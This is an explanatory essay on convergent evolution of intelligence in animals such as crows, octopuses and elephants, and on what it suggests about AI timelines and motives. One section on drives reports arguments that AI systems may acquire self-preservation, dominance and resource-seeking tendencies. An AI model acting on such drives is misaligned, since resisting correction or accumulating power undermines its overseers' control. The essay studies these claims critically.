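# What Convergent Evolution of Animal Intelligence Implies for AI Timelines and Motivations

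## What convergent evolution is and why AI forecasters use it

Convergent evolution is the separate origin of a similar trait in lineages whose common ancestor lacked it. Birds, bats and insects all fly, for example, but their common ancestor did not. Complex cognition appears to be another example. Apes, elephants, crows, parrots and octopuses all learn and solve problems flexibly, although their last common ancestor was probably a small worm with hardly any brain. Since the 1970s, some forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have argued that if natural selection, which has no foresight, produced intelligence several times, engineers should not find it impossibly hard to build. Other writers have asked whether the motives of intelligent animals, such as protecting themselves, exploring and competing for rank, come with intelligence or only with being an animal.

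### Convergence and homology

Sharks and dolphins have very similar body shapes, but dolphins descend from four-legged land mammals, so their lineage evolved the shape independently. *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment* (Kulveit and Hadshar, 2023) explains the resemblance by hydrodynamics, since both animals need to swim fast without wasting energy and much the same shape works for both. Ichthyosaurs, a group of extinct marine reptiles, also had this shape.

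Similarity can also come from inheritance, which biologists call homology. Many animals have hooves, but they inherited them from a common ancestor, so the spread of hooves shows only that hooves are not a handicap. To judge how readily a trait evolves, we have to count its separate origins rather than the species that have it, because each origin is a new trial with the same result. Kulveit and Hadshar list primates, apes, corvids (the crow family), cetaceans (whales and dolphins) and elephants as lineages in which higher intelligence evolved. Apes may not count as a separate origin by Kulveit and Hadshar's own test, because they are primates and may owe much of their intelligence to the same ancestors as monkeys do.

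Both kinds of similarity can occur in one organ. Kulveit and Hadshar cite an estimate that visual organs arose separately "possibly hundreds of times". Yet all animals with eyes use opsins, a family of light-sensitive proteins, and some of the same regulatory genes. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that the common ancestor of these animals already had both. Biologists use the term "deep homology" for shared genetic machinery underlying traits that arose separately. Octopus and human eyes evolved separately but share some of this machinery, and the same could be true of brains.

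Every convergence depends on some shared starting point. Kulveit and Hadshar picture a space of possible organisms with basins in it. A lineage that enters a basin comes under a selection pressure that moves it towards an attractor state. For sharks and dolphins, the basin is a certain way of hunting fish in water, the pressure is the physics of swimming, and the attractor is the streamlined body. Entry also seems to require a backbone, since invertebrates in the same conditions do not develop that body. The outcome is fairly predictable inside the basin, but the basin's edges are hard to find because the successful lineages share many features, only some of which were necessary.

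Nobody has settled which conditions lead evolution to produce intelligence. One hypothesis is an arms race in social skill. A bigger brain uses more energy, and the benefit soon stops justifying that energy if the brain only models a fixed environment slightly better. When the important part of the environment is other minds of similar complexity, there is always more to model. *Time in mind*, a review of research on how animals and people perceive and remember time, attributes the likeness between corvids and great apes partly to social life and partly to food supplies that vary from place to place and over time. Octopuses mostly live alone, so the social explanation fits them badly. The question matters to AI forecasters because if evolution converges on intelligence only in creatures that must feed themselves, AI systems fall outside the pattern and the animal cases reveal little about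 them.

Kulveit and Hadshar use a thought experiment to explain why the pressures behind convergent evolution might also act on AI. Alien scientists who knew nothing of our physics could probably work out a decent amount of it from recurring body shapes, given only three-dimensional models of Earth's animals and some evolutionary history. People who study minds are in a similar position because they can see the outcomes but don't know the laws. Evolution searched through control algorithms and ways of processing information as well as body shapes, so convergence across very different species, or across biology, culture and technology, may point to a pressure that acts on AI too. This is more a research programme than a finding. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) offers a possible example in AI, where models with different architectures and training methods, some trained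 on text and some on video, appear to arrive at comparable internal representations. But humans choose the architectures and curate the data, and the similarity between two models may be closer to homology than convergence if both learned from much the same material.

### A family tree with dates

How much an animal adds to the case depends on how long ago its lineage split from ours and what the last common ancestor was like.

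| Compared with humans | Last common ancestor lived | Kind of animal |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | about 6 million years ago | an ape |
| Elephants | about 100 million years ago | an early placental mammal |
| Crows and parrots | about 320 million years ago, perhaps nearer 360 million | an early four-limbed land animal |
| Octopuses | at least 560 million years ago | a tiny wormlike creature |

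The table includes chimpanzees for contrast. We and they probably inherited most of our shared mental abilities from a common ancestor, so chimpanzees add little to the count of separate origins. The elephant date is fairly secure. *The Interrelationships of Placental Mammals and the Limits of Phylogenetic Inference*, a genome-scale study, dates the first split among living placental mammals, which separated elephants from humans, to between 86 and 100 million years ago.

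Shulman and Bostrom dated the last common ancestor of crows and humans to 300 million years ago, and *Time in mind* dates it to 320 million. These estimates came from fossils of early amniotes, the group that contains mammals, reptiles and birds. *Earliest amniote tracks recalibrate the timeline of tetrapod evolution* then described clawed footprints in Australian rock that push the group's likely origin back by at least 35 to 40 million years, to around the start of the Carboniferous, about 359 million years ago.

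Biologists disagree most about the octopus. Humans and octopuses are both bilaterians, animals with matching left and right sides, and the earliest fossil evidence of this group is about 555 to 560 million years old. To reach further back, researchers use molecular clocks, which convert genetic differences between living species into time. One way to calibrate a clock is to set a maximum age using a rock deposit that contains no animals but would have preserved them if they had existed. *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa* relies on fairly young deposits of this kind and dates the origin of bilaterians to between 569 and 582 million years ago. In *Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence estimates for animals*, Lole Durbin, Anttila and colleagues (2026) object to one such calibration, a Chinese deposit about 590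 million years old. They examined a Mongolian deposit with similar preservation and similar microfossils, laid down when animals certainly existed, and found no definite animals there either. The absence of animals from the Chinese deposit is therefore weak evidence that none had evolved. When they used older deposits to set the maximum age, their central estimates for the origin of bilaterians ranged from 667 to 692 million years ago.

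Moving the date of the common ancestor by a hundred million years makes little difference to the argument about AI. On every estimate, the ancestor had an extremely simple nervous system, and octopuses evolved their large brains from it independently of vertebrates.

### What counts as intelligence

A definition of intelligence that covers both an octopus and a computer has to describe what a system can do. *NSF Workshop Report*, from a meeting on animal behaviour, defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* defines it as flexible problem-solving and notes that this does not rule out artificial systems in advance. Here, "intelligence" means flexible learning, planning and problem-solving, and implies nothing about consciousness.

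To claim human-level ability is to make a separate and much stronger claim. Shulman and Bostrom use the term for a system that matches or exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and they note that no animal lineage other than ours has produced one. Convergence is therefore direct evidence about the first kind of ability, and it bears on human-level ability only by extrapolation.

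### From several origins to "not very hard to build"

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), Hans Moravec, then at Stanford University, used evidence from animals to argue about machines. He considered some species of both vertebrates and molluscs intelligent, and he thought the two groups' common ancestor was something like a hydra with a primitive net of nerves. He also cited birds, since mammals use the cortex for some kinds of learning that birds perform with other parts of the forebrain.

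Moravec makes the step from evolution to engineering most clearly in a companion essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976, revised 1978). He argues that natural selection and human technology are the same sort of process. Both try many possibilities, keep the best and build larger things out of parts that already work, and both have limited time and material. If so, nothing that has evolved should be impossibly hard for us to design. He compares this with flight, which birds, bats and insects showed was possible for things heavier than air. Once engineers had enough power for the weight, they surpassed the animals within a few decades.

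Moravec thought AI still lacked the computing power it needed. He estimated that the human visual system performs 10,000 simple operations a second, each on an image of a million pixels. The PDP-10, then the standard computer of AI research, took 160 seconds to do one such operation, so it was too slow by a factor of 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million. He thought electronics could close a gap of about that size in ten years, and that human equivalence might arrive by the next decade. It did not, which is strong evidence against his estimate of what AI lacked, but much weaker evidence against the modest claim that what evolved can be built. Some of his animal evidence was also thin. Part of his case for octopus intelligence came from a Cousteau film in which an octopus pulls the cork out of a fishbowl to get at a lobster.

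John McCarthy, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, wrote a sceptical reply the same month. In his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he saw no guarantee that the AI ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He thought the field was short of ideas, and suspected that existing computers could reach human level if programmed well enough. He also objected that evolution cannot reach some possible designs, so the fact that animals have nerve nets does not show that nets are the best way to build a mind. The main inference is from what evolved to what engineers can design, so this objection does not undermine it.

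Moravec and McCarthy also disagreed about whether individual humans are the most intelligent animals. McCarthy thought they probably are, while Moravec thought they probably aren't and that dolphins are as good as people at many kinds of problem solving. If Moravec had been right, human-level intelligence would itself be a convergent trait and the case for AI would be far stronger, but nobody has found evidence that he was.

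The philosopher David Chalmers later put the reasoning into premises. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues as follows:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.
3. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

"AI" here means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "before long" means within centuries, and "defeaters" are things like a disaster or a decision to stop. The reason for the second premise is that evolution works without forethought, while people can plan and so should produce AI much faster. Chalmers acknowledges a critic could object that evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too complex for anyone to reproduce, and he claims only a prima facie case.

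This version relies on a single success, our own, which is compatible with almost any amount of luck. Shulman and Bostrom stress that the sample is also biased, because a species that had failed to evolve intelligence would not be around to ask the question. Octopuses and crows help with this bias because they are not our ancestors, so we would be here to ask whether or not they had become intelligent. Their existence makes luck a poorer explanation for the step from worm-level to crow-level intelligence, but it is much weaker evidence about the step from crow to human.

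### Compute and timelines

Forecasters now use FLOP to measure what Moravec called raw power. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Japan's K computer, the fastest in the world when Shulman and Bostrom wrote, ran at about 10^16 FLOP/s, so it would perform roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP in a year of continuous use. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that developers use to train an AI model, that is, to adjust it to data until it performs well. The evolution anchor sets the training compute for human-level AI equal to the computation done by all animal nervous systems over evolutionary history.

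An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated level of ability or impact. Chalmers gave a rough one in 2010, saying he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades but thought it more likely than not before 2100. As of December 2026, AI agents often complete software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or longer, AI has settled several of the best-known open problems in mathematics, and it writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Moravec had to argue that intelligent machines were feasible, but there is now little doubt about that, and the animal evidence matters mainly for estimating how hard the remaining progress will be.

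### From shared drives to the motives of machines

A drive is a lasting tendency to seek or avoid something across many situations, such as self-preservation, curiosity or dominance. The second inference from the animal record is that AI systems will have certain drives because those drives came with intelligence each time it evolved. Boudry and Friederich report in *The Selfish Machine?* that Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, makes a related argument. He argues that AI systems will themselves undergo natural selection, which will give them instinctive drives for self-preservation, dominance and the accumulation of resources. On his account, the drives come from selection, whatever the level of intelligence. Instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals such as staying operational, does not depend on evolutionary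 history.

A trait shared by intelligent species is evidence that intelligence leads to it only if the trait evolved separately in each lineage (convergence) rather than being inherited from a common ancestor (homology). The wormlike ancestor of crows and octopuses presumably already moved towards food and away from harm. If so, both lineages inherited the beginnings of self-preservation long before either became intelligent, and finding it in both is no evidence that intelligence leads to it. A drive that the ancestor lacked, and that appeared separately in the intelligent lineages, would be much better evidence. Even then, every animal is a product of natural selection, so evidence from animals alone cannot separate the effects of intelligence from the effects of having evolved.

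Kulveit and Hadshar suspect that some properties which AI safety researchers assume to be convergent may be so only under conditions that do not extend to advanced AI. Their example of agency, meaning behaviour that an observer can predict by attributing goals, shows that convergence can be partial. Many animals have some agency, but most are not strongly agentic, and predicting what one will do usually requires knowing its instincts and habits as well as its goal. They tentatively suggest that this is because pursuing a goal coherently takes more information processing, which often does not benefit an animal enough to be worthwhile. If they are right, AI systems with computation to spare could pursue their goals more consistently than animals do, whatever those goals turn out to be.

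## What behavioural experiments show about intelligence in distant lineages

The idea that intelligence evolved several times depends on comparing animals that cannot describe their reasoning. Researchers have to infer ability from choices, and an animal can make the right choice through foresight, training or an inherited routine. Most disputes in this field are about whether an experiment has ruled out the simpler explanations.

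### Planning in ravens and crows

The early evidence that birds plan came mostly from food storing. Scrub jays, for instance, store the kind of food they will need at a particular place the next morning. But jays store food by habit, so critics could attribute this to a specialised adaptation. In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) therefore gave ravens two tasks unrelated to storing food. One required a tool, which ravens do not habitually use, and the other required trading with a human, which nobody has seen them do in the wild.

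Five hand-raised adult ravens took part, four in each task. In the tool task, a raven had five trials to learn that a stone of a certain size would get food out of a box, and could also discover that other objects would not. The next day it saw the box with food inside but had no stone, and watched the experimenters take the box away. An hour later, in a different place, it could choose one item from a tray holding the stone and three useless objects. The experimenters brought the box back 15 minutes later. In the trading task, the ravens first practised exchanging a bottle cap for food 35 times. They then chose from similar trays, well before the person who would trade with them appeared.

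The ravens chose the stone and used it successfully in about 79% of trials. They picked the bottle cap 143 times out of 144 but later traded only 78% of the caps. One female was excluded from the remaining tool tests because she invented a way to open the box without the stone. After a 17-hour delay, the success rates were 89% for the stone and 96% for the cap. All the birds chose correctly on their first trial in each task, before any delayed reward could have taught them to.

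Kabadayi and Osvath then added a small piece of food to the tray. The ravens chose the stone or the cap instead in nearly three-quarters of trials when they had to wait 15 minutes for the bigger reward, and in every trial when they could collect it straight away. Kabadayi and Osvath took the difference as a sign that the birds were considering when the reward would come, and did not just like the stone. The ravens did at least as well as great apes in the tool task and better in trading. Monkeys fail such tasks, so apes and ravens probably did not both inherit the ability from their common ancestor.

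The comparison between ravens and apes in trading is less reliable than the ravens' own scores. An earlier experiment suggested that apes could not save an object and exchange it after a long delay, but *Great apes can defer exchange*, a replication, found that chimpanzees and orangutans could.

### The associative-learning objection

Associative learning is the forming of links between stimuli, actions and rewards through experience. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, argued that it could account for the ravens' behaviour without any foresight. His model stores two kinds of value. The first, v, is the estimated value of performing behaviour B when the animal perceives stimulus S. The second, w, is the learned value of the stimulus itself. When the animal perceives S, performs B and then meets a new stimulus S′, both values change:

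Δv(S→B) = α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)]

Δw(S) = α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

Here u is an inborn value, which Lind set at 6 for the good food and 2 for the small snack, and α is the learning rate, which he set at 0.2. The animal chooses each behaviour with a probability proportional to exp(βv), where a larger β means less exploration.

Suppose the box starts with no learned value. One rewarded trial raises its w to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, a second raises it to 1.2 + 0.2 × (6 − 1.2) = 2.16, and further trials take it towards 6. The stone then gains value from the box in the same way, because picking up the stone leads to the box. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement, and animal trainers use it to teach a rabbit to work for the sound of a clicker that has often come before food. With enough practice, the stone is worth almost as much as the good food. The model then selects the stone over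 the snack, which looks like self-control.

Lind put 500 simulated animals through the same training and tests as the ravens. They chose well in the first test, did worse when the snack was on the tray and became nearly perfect when they could use the object at once. Lind attributes the near-perfect scores to the fact that every correct choice in this last version led directly to food, whereas in the delayed versions the animals got food only every second time they handled the right object. The model also explains the correct first choices, since the ravens had already learned during training which objects led to food. When Lind simulated an older experiment with apes, the model did worse, as the real apes had, because the apes had received less training. However, the real ravens did better than the simulated ones in the tool task, possibly because they had years of experience with objects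 and people. A version of the model without w failed altogether, so the simplest kind of association is not enough.

Lind concludes that nobody can rule out associative learning in these experiments, which is a weaker claim than that ravens cannot plan. There is also some evidence that birds can do more than learn by association. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, a review of bird cognition, describes chicks that had no earlier experience of barrier problems but worked out how to get round one by first moving away from what they wanted.

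The objection has two opposite effects for forecasters. Lind's model resembles the reinforcement learning used in AI, and he finds it odd that people credit such methods with beating humans at Go and chess but dismiss them as explanations of clever animals. If a rule this simple can produce behaviour that looks like planning, that behaviour should be easier to engineer. But most vertebrates and invertebrates learn in both of the ways the model combines, so ravens and apes may have inherited the important part from a distant common ancestor. Their similar scores would then be partly homology, and weaker evidence of separate origins.

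### A stricter planning test

Lind's explanation works because only one object on the tray had ever led to a reward for the animal. Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, removed this weakness by offering the crows several useful tools at once. The team included researchers who had disagreed in print about whether animals plan, and it registered its method in advance.

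Researchers taught New Caledonian crows, a species that makes tools in the wild, to use a stick with a tube, a stone with a collapsing platform and a hook with a food dispenser. The crows also learned a timetable in which they saw one of the devices with food in it for a minute, chose from five objects in the next compartment five minutes later, and got access to the device ten minutes after that. They practised this timetable only with the tube, for which the right tool was the stick. In the test they saw the platform or the dispenser instead, in alternating trials. A crow that chose whatever had earned the most food on this timetable would have picked the stick, which was the wrong tool in every test trial.

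A crow choosing at random would have been right in two trials out of ten. Three of the four crows scored nine, seven and seven, and the fourth scored three. This is better evidence of planning than the raven experiment, but Boeckle and colleagues could not completely exclude associative learning. The crows had learned beforehand which tool worked with which device, so seeing the platform may have reminded them of the stone, which they then kept in mind for five minutes. That would require memory, but not imagining the future. The researchers suggest testing for understanding by destroying the device in front of the crow and seeing whether it still picks the tool.

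Nine crows started the experiment and five dropped out during training, so the result describes what some crows can do after a lot of preparation. The same crow's scores also vary between tasks. Saturn, the crow that scored three out of ten, seems to be the bird that made no mistakes in 20 trials of a multi-step tool problem in *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*.

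### Ravens on a test made for apes

When an experiment tests a single skill, readers may suspect that the researchers chose the skill to suit the animal. A battery of varied tasks reduces this concern. Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020), in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, adapted a battery that other researchers had used to compare chimpanzees, orangutans and two-year-old children. It has nine tasks about the physical world and six about the social world. In one, the experimenter hides food under one of three cups and swaps the cups around. In another, the experimenter shakes an empty cup, and the animal has to infer from the silence that the food is in the other cup.

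Eight hand-raised ravens took the tests at four, eight, twelve and sixteen months old, though one stopped cooperating during the second round. They did as well at four months as at sixteen. They matched the apes on understanding quantities and reading a person's intentions, scored slightly lower on understanding causes and communication, and did clearly worse on spatial tasks. Pika and colleagues describe the ravens as on a par with apes except in spatial skills. The evidence that performance differed between types of task is borderline (p = 0.059).

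The poor spatial result is surprising, because ravens fly acrobatically and live partly by finding food that they or others have hidden. Pika and colleagues suggest that the ravens may have seen the experimenter as a rival for the food, which would lower their scores whatever their spatial ability. Another team gave the same kind of battery to four parrot species, and the birds performed at chance on every scale, although parrots do very well in other research. The two people who tested the ravens had also raised them, whereas the parrots were tested by fourteen people, none of whom had raised them. A score on such a battery partly measures how comfortable the animal is with the tester.

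### Betty's hook

The most famous evidence for insight in birds comes from Betty, a captive New Caledonian crow who in 2002 bent straight garden wire into a hook and used it to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. Wild New Caledonian crows were known to make hooks from forked twigs, but nobody had seen them bend anything, so Betty appeared to have invented a solution to a new problem. According to *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?*, a study of cockatoos, human children fail this task up to the age of five, and most do not succeed until they are eight.

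Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues (2016) reported in *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows* that wild crows routinely bend tools. They gave 18 wild-caught crows natural plant material and food hidden in drilled logs. The crows made 85 hooked tools, and ten crows deliberately bent the shafts. One technique was to wedge the stick upright in a hole and pull it sideways, as the captive crow Betty had done with wire. Betty grew up in the wild, so she may have been using a technique she already knew.

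Rutz and colleagues allow that Betty may have understood something of what she was doing, but they point out that the original experiment lacked a simple control, a task in which a straight wire would have worked, to see whether she bent it anyway. They think rooks now provide a better case, since captive rooks have also made hooks from wire and wild rooks do not seem to use foraging tools. Researchers still need to check, however, whether rooks bend materials when building nests. The explanation for Betty's behaviour took 14 years to find, even though many people were studying her species. Similar explanations could yet be found for the behaviour of less familiar animals such as cuttlefish.

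### Cuttlefish and octopuses

Cuttlefish are cephalopods, like octopuses, but are easier to test in some ways because they will approach a visual signal for food. The University of Cambridge's *Cuttlefish show their intelligence by snubbing sub standard snacks* describes an experiment in which six cuttlefish could eat a piece of king prawn immediately or wait for a live grass shrimp, which they preferred. The experimenters lengthened the wait in steps of ten seconds. All six waited, and ScienceAlert's *Cephalopods passed a cognitive test designed for human children* reports that the longest delays they tolerated were between 50 and 130 seconds, comparable to those of chimpanzees, crows and parrots. In a control condition, the shrimp stayed visible behind a door that never opened, and the cuttlefish did not wait, which rules out the idea that they were just slow to eat prawn.

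The cuttlefish that waited longest were also the quickest to learn which of two markers signalled food and to adjust when the experimenters swapped the markers. The researchers saw this as a link between self-control and intelligence, but six animals are too few to establish the correlation firmly. They also suggest that cuttlefish may benefit from waiting for good prey because they spend long periods motionless and camouflaged on the sea bed and expose themselves only briefly to hunt. Lind's objection applies here too, since an animal can learn to wait as it learns any other rewarded behaviour.

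In *Cuttlefish retrieve whether they smelt or saw a previously encountered item*, Billard, Clayton and Jozet-Alves (2020) tested source memory, the ability to remember how one learned something. Nine cuttlefish learned, in 56 trials on average, to approach one panel after seeing a crab in a glass tube, another after smelling crab in the water, and a third after neither. When the experimenters then added a delay between the crab and the panels, all the cuttlefish chose correctly after one hour and most did after three. But when the experimenters replaced the crab with a shrimp, only five of the nine chose correctly after one hour, and only three did after three hours, which is no better than guessing. The cuttlefish had apparently learned only about the sight and smell of crabs.

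In a second experiment, the team trained cuttlefish with crabs, shrimp and fish, then tested them with something new, such as a mussel. This time all five that completed the test chose correctly after three hours. If they had been guessing between the two panels, all five would have been right about 3% of the time. The varied training seems to have taught them a general rule about seeing and smelling. But they might still have relied on a sense of familiarity with whichever kind of signal came last. The researchers plan to test this by presenting two items in succession, one by sight and the other by smell.

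Billard, Schnell and colleagues (2020), in *Cuttlefish show flexible and future-dependent foraging cognition*, found that cuttlefish ate fewer crabs by day when shrimp, their favourite food, arrived predictably every night. When the shrimp became unpredictable, the cuttlefish went back to eating more crabs. An animal could learn this pattern without imagining the coming evening, so the result is better evidence for flexible learning than for foresight.

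The best-known octopus behaviour comes from field observation. Julian Finn and Mark Norman of Museum Victoria saw veined octopuses in Indonesia carry halved coconut shells under their bodies and later assemble them into a shelter. They were observing 20 octopuses, according to National Geographic's *"Bizarre" Octopuses Carry Coconuts as Instant Shelters* (2009), and saw four of them do this on dives between 1998 and 2008, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The veined octopus' coconut shelters may be first evidence of tool use* (2009). Although the behaviour invites comparison with a hermit crab moving into an empty shell, Scientific American's *A tool-wielding octopus?* reports that the researchers consider the octopuses true tool users. The octopuses carry an awkward object that is useful only later, but without an experiment nobody knows whether they anticipate needing it or inherit the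 habit. Rutz and colleagues raised the same question about Betty.

### Bees, dolphins and elephants

Insects have the same last common ancestor with us as octopuses do, and insect brains are tiny. Giurfa, Zhang and colleagues (2001), in *The concepts of 'sameness' and 'difference' in an insect*, showed honeybees a sample at the entrance to a Y-shaped maze and rewarded them for entering the arm marked with the same thing. Bees trained on colours then matched new black-and-white patterns, and bees trained on smells transferred the rule to colours. Cope, Vasilaki and colleagues (2018), in *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network inspired by the insect brain*, reproduced this apparently abstract matching with a small simulated circuit whose neurons respond less to something they have just processed. The circuit uses that weaker response to tell same from different.

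Bumblebees can also learn from one another. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) describes a box that a bee could open only by pushing one tab out of the way and then pushing another. Bees with no teacher never solved it, even after days of access. The experimenters could train demonstrators only by temporarily rewarding the first push, which normally went unrewarded. About a third of the bees that spent time with a demonstrator then learned the whole sequence without that extra reward. They may have copied the demonstrators, or the demonstrators may only have drawn their attention to the two tabs, leaving them to learn the rest by trial and error.

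To test whether dolphins understand sentences, Herman, Richards and Wolz (1984), in *Comprehension of sentences by bottlenosed dolphins*, taught one dolphin a vocabulary of gestures and another a vocabulary of artificial sounds. Word order mattered, so the same words could mean taking a hoop to a pipe or a pipe to a hoop. Both dolphins responded correctly to new sentences far more often than expected by chance. Critics who had trained sea lions on a similar system replied that the animals could do this with a few learned rules about the position of each sign. Two dolphins are also a very small sample from which to judge a species.

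One of the better-controlled experiments on elephants tested cooperation. Plotnik, Lair and colleagues (*Elephants know when they need a helping trunk in a cooperative task*, 2011) threaded a single rope around a food table so that two Asian elephants had to pull both ends together. If one pulled alone, the rope slid out and neither could get the food. Elephants that arrived first learned to wait up to 45 seconds for a partner, and they mostly did not pull when the partner could not reach its end. They may have understood why they needed the partner, or they may have learned to pull only when another elephant was at the rope.

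### How a ranking changed when crows joined it

In the largest attempt to place species on one scale and see what predicts their position, MacLean and colleagues in 2014 gave two tests of inhibition to 567 animals from 36 species. *The comparative science of "self-control"* describes both tests. In the first, called A-not-B, an animal repeatedly finds food in one place, then watches someone move it to another, and has to search in the new place. In the second, it learns to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder and is then given a transparent one. It fails if it reaches straight for the visible food and hits the wall. Absolute brain volume predicted the scores best, and the size of a species' social groups predicted them poorly.

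If this held generally, it would suggest that intelligence depends on absolute brain size. But the sample of 36 species consisted mostly of primates and other mammals, with very few birds. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation despite smaller brains* later reported that three members of the crow family did as well as great apes. Crow brains are far smaller, though densely packed with neurons, so absolute size may not be the right predictor across distant groups. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports similar success in a smaller songbird.

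The choice of test matters just as much. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals or birds* reanalysed the A-not-B scores and found that monkeys and apes were the only group to beat chance, though the analysis included only three bird species. One test therefore groups crows with apes, while the other separates monkeys and apes from all the other animals. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor at measuring it?* notes that parrots are among the best animals at turning down a small reward for a later, larger one. That ability may differ from the ability to stop a reaching movement, although researchers have called both self-control.

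Small samples are a bigger problem for comparing species than for showing that a species has an ability. Three crows that choose the right tool are enough to show that a crow can do it, because that claim needs only one clear example. Showing that crows are better than parrots or equal to apes requires typical scores for each species on a test that is equally fair to all of them. Miller, Boeckle and colleagues (2019), in *Self-control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates*, reviewed experiments on waiting for food and still listed finding the best measure among the open problems.

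Even a fair test with a large sample can leave the mental process unknown. *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows* describes an experiment in which pigeons appeared to repeat the famous feat of chimpanzees that stacked boxes to reach food. The experimenters had trained the pigeons to push a box and, in separate sessions, to climb on a box and peck at a picture of a banana. The birds then combined the two skills. People who saw only the final performance would have had good reason to call it insight. This uncertainty matters less for AI forecasting than for psychology, because forecasters want to know whether evolution repeatedly produced the capability. It matters more when they use an animal's score to predict how that animal, or a machine with a similar score, would handle a new problem.

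### Which abilities recur

There is good evidence that both birds and cephalopods remember particular events. Scrub jays remember what food they stored, where they stored it and how long ago. *Episodic-like memory is preserved with age in cuttlefish* describes a similar test that cuttlefish pass. They learn that their less preferred prey returns to one place after an hour and their preferred prey returns to another after three hours. To choose well, they have to recall what they last ate, where they ate it and how long ago. Researchers call this "episodic-like" memory because they cannot tell whether the animal relives the event as a person might. *Time in mind* concludes that elements of such abilities probably arise under convergent pressures, but does not settle which evolutionary routes led to them.

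Inhibition recurs even more widely, in apes, crows, parrots and cuttlefish, which makes it less informative about intelligence. Lind points out that sunfish and shore crabs reject poor food when they expect better. Some restraint of this kind may come with ordinary learning, so that only the ability to wait through long delays sets the cleverer animals apart.

The experiments support causal tool use, meaning choosing or making a tool to suit the problem, in apes and the crow family. Octopuses' use of coconut shells would be a third case, in by far the most distant lineage, if someone showed that they choose shells with a later use in mind. Apes and crows are also the two strong cases of planning for a future need, though the evidence for planning depends on how much of their success associative learning explains.

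Humans are the only known species with open-ended language, which lets speakers combine words into an unlimited number of new messages on any subject. The dolphins understood new combinations of a small set of signs that people had taught them, but they did not use the signs to hold conversations of their own.

Cumulative technology, in which each generation improves on the tools of the last, also has no clear example outside humans, although crows come close. In parts of New Caledonia, crows cut tapered tools from pandanus leaves in up to four steps. *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in-between*, a review of how tool use originates, reports that captive adults without experience of these tools do not make them when given the leaves, even if they are skilled with sticks. Young crows watch their parents closely and take a year or more to become proficient. This suggests that young crows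 learn the technique from their parents, but other researchers dispute it, and a tradition must also improve over time to count as cumulative. The bumblebee experiment showed that animals can learn from others a technique they would not have discovered alone. Cumulative technology also requires this ability, but no bee went on to add a third step to the technique.

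## What brain anatomy and gene expression show about separate origins

Crows and apes solve some of the same problems, but both could be using circuits inherited from their last common ancestor. Behavioural experiments can't show whether they are, because an inherited circuit and one that evolved separately can produce the same choice. Biologists therefore compare how neurons in the two brains connect, which genes they express, and when and where they form in the embryo.

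### The dispute between Karten and Puelles

Most of the argument is about the pallium, the upper part of the vertebrate forebrain. In mammals, much of it forms the neocortex, a six-layered sheet of neurons that humans rely on for language and reasoning. In birds, the pallium consists mostly of clusters of neurons without obvious layers, and the largest group of clusters is the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR). Early twentieth-century anatomists thought complex cognition needed a neocortex, which birds lack, so they assumed birds acted by reflex.

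Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* describes how this view changed. In the 1960s Harvey Karten, a neuroanatomist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, traced the connections in pigeon brains and found that the DVR had circuits much like those of the neocortex. In both, one group of neurons receives sensory signals from the thalamus, a relay station deeper in the brain. A second group combines these signals, and a third sends the result out of the pallium. Karten concluded in 1969 that birds and mammals had inherited this circuit from their common ancestor.

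A few decades later, Luis Puelles of the University of Murcia compared embryos and found that the neocortex and the DVR grow from different parts of the embryonic pallium. He inferred, contrary to Karten, that they evolved separately. Karten's followers kept comparing adult circuits while Puelles's compared embryos, so neither group found the other's evidence very persuasive.

### The three studies of February 2025

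In February 2025, *Science* published three studies that compared the brains cell by cell. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues first examined the order in which embryos produce the circuit's neurons. They injected chick and gecko embryos at three stages with a chemical that dividing cells take up into their DNA, which marks the neurons born at that time, and compared the results with the known sequence in mice.

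In the mouse neocortex, a neuron's birth date largely predicts its function. Neurons that receive thalamic signals form after some other types, and neurons that combine signals form last. In the chick's DVR, the receiving neurons form first, and the last neurons to form don't join the circuit. Birth date did not predict function in the chick's hyperpallium, a second sensory area that grows from the same embryonic region as the neocortex. The gecko's DVR developed like the chick's, but its dorsal cortex, a thin layered area, produced its output neurons first, as in mammals. The gecko evidence comes from only two or three embryos per stage.

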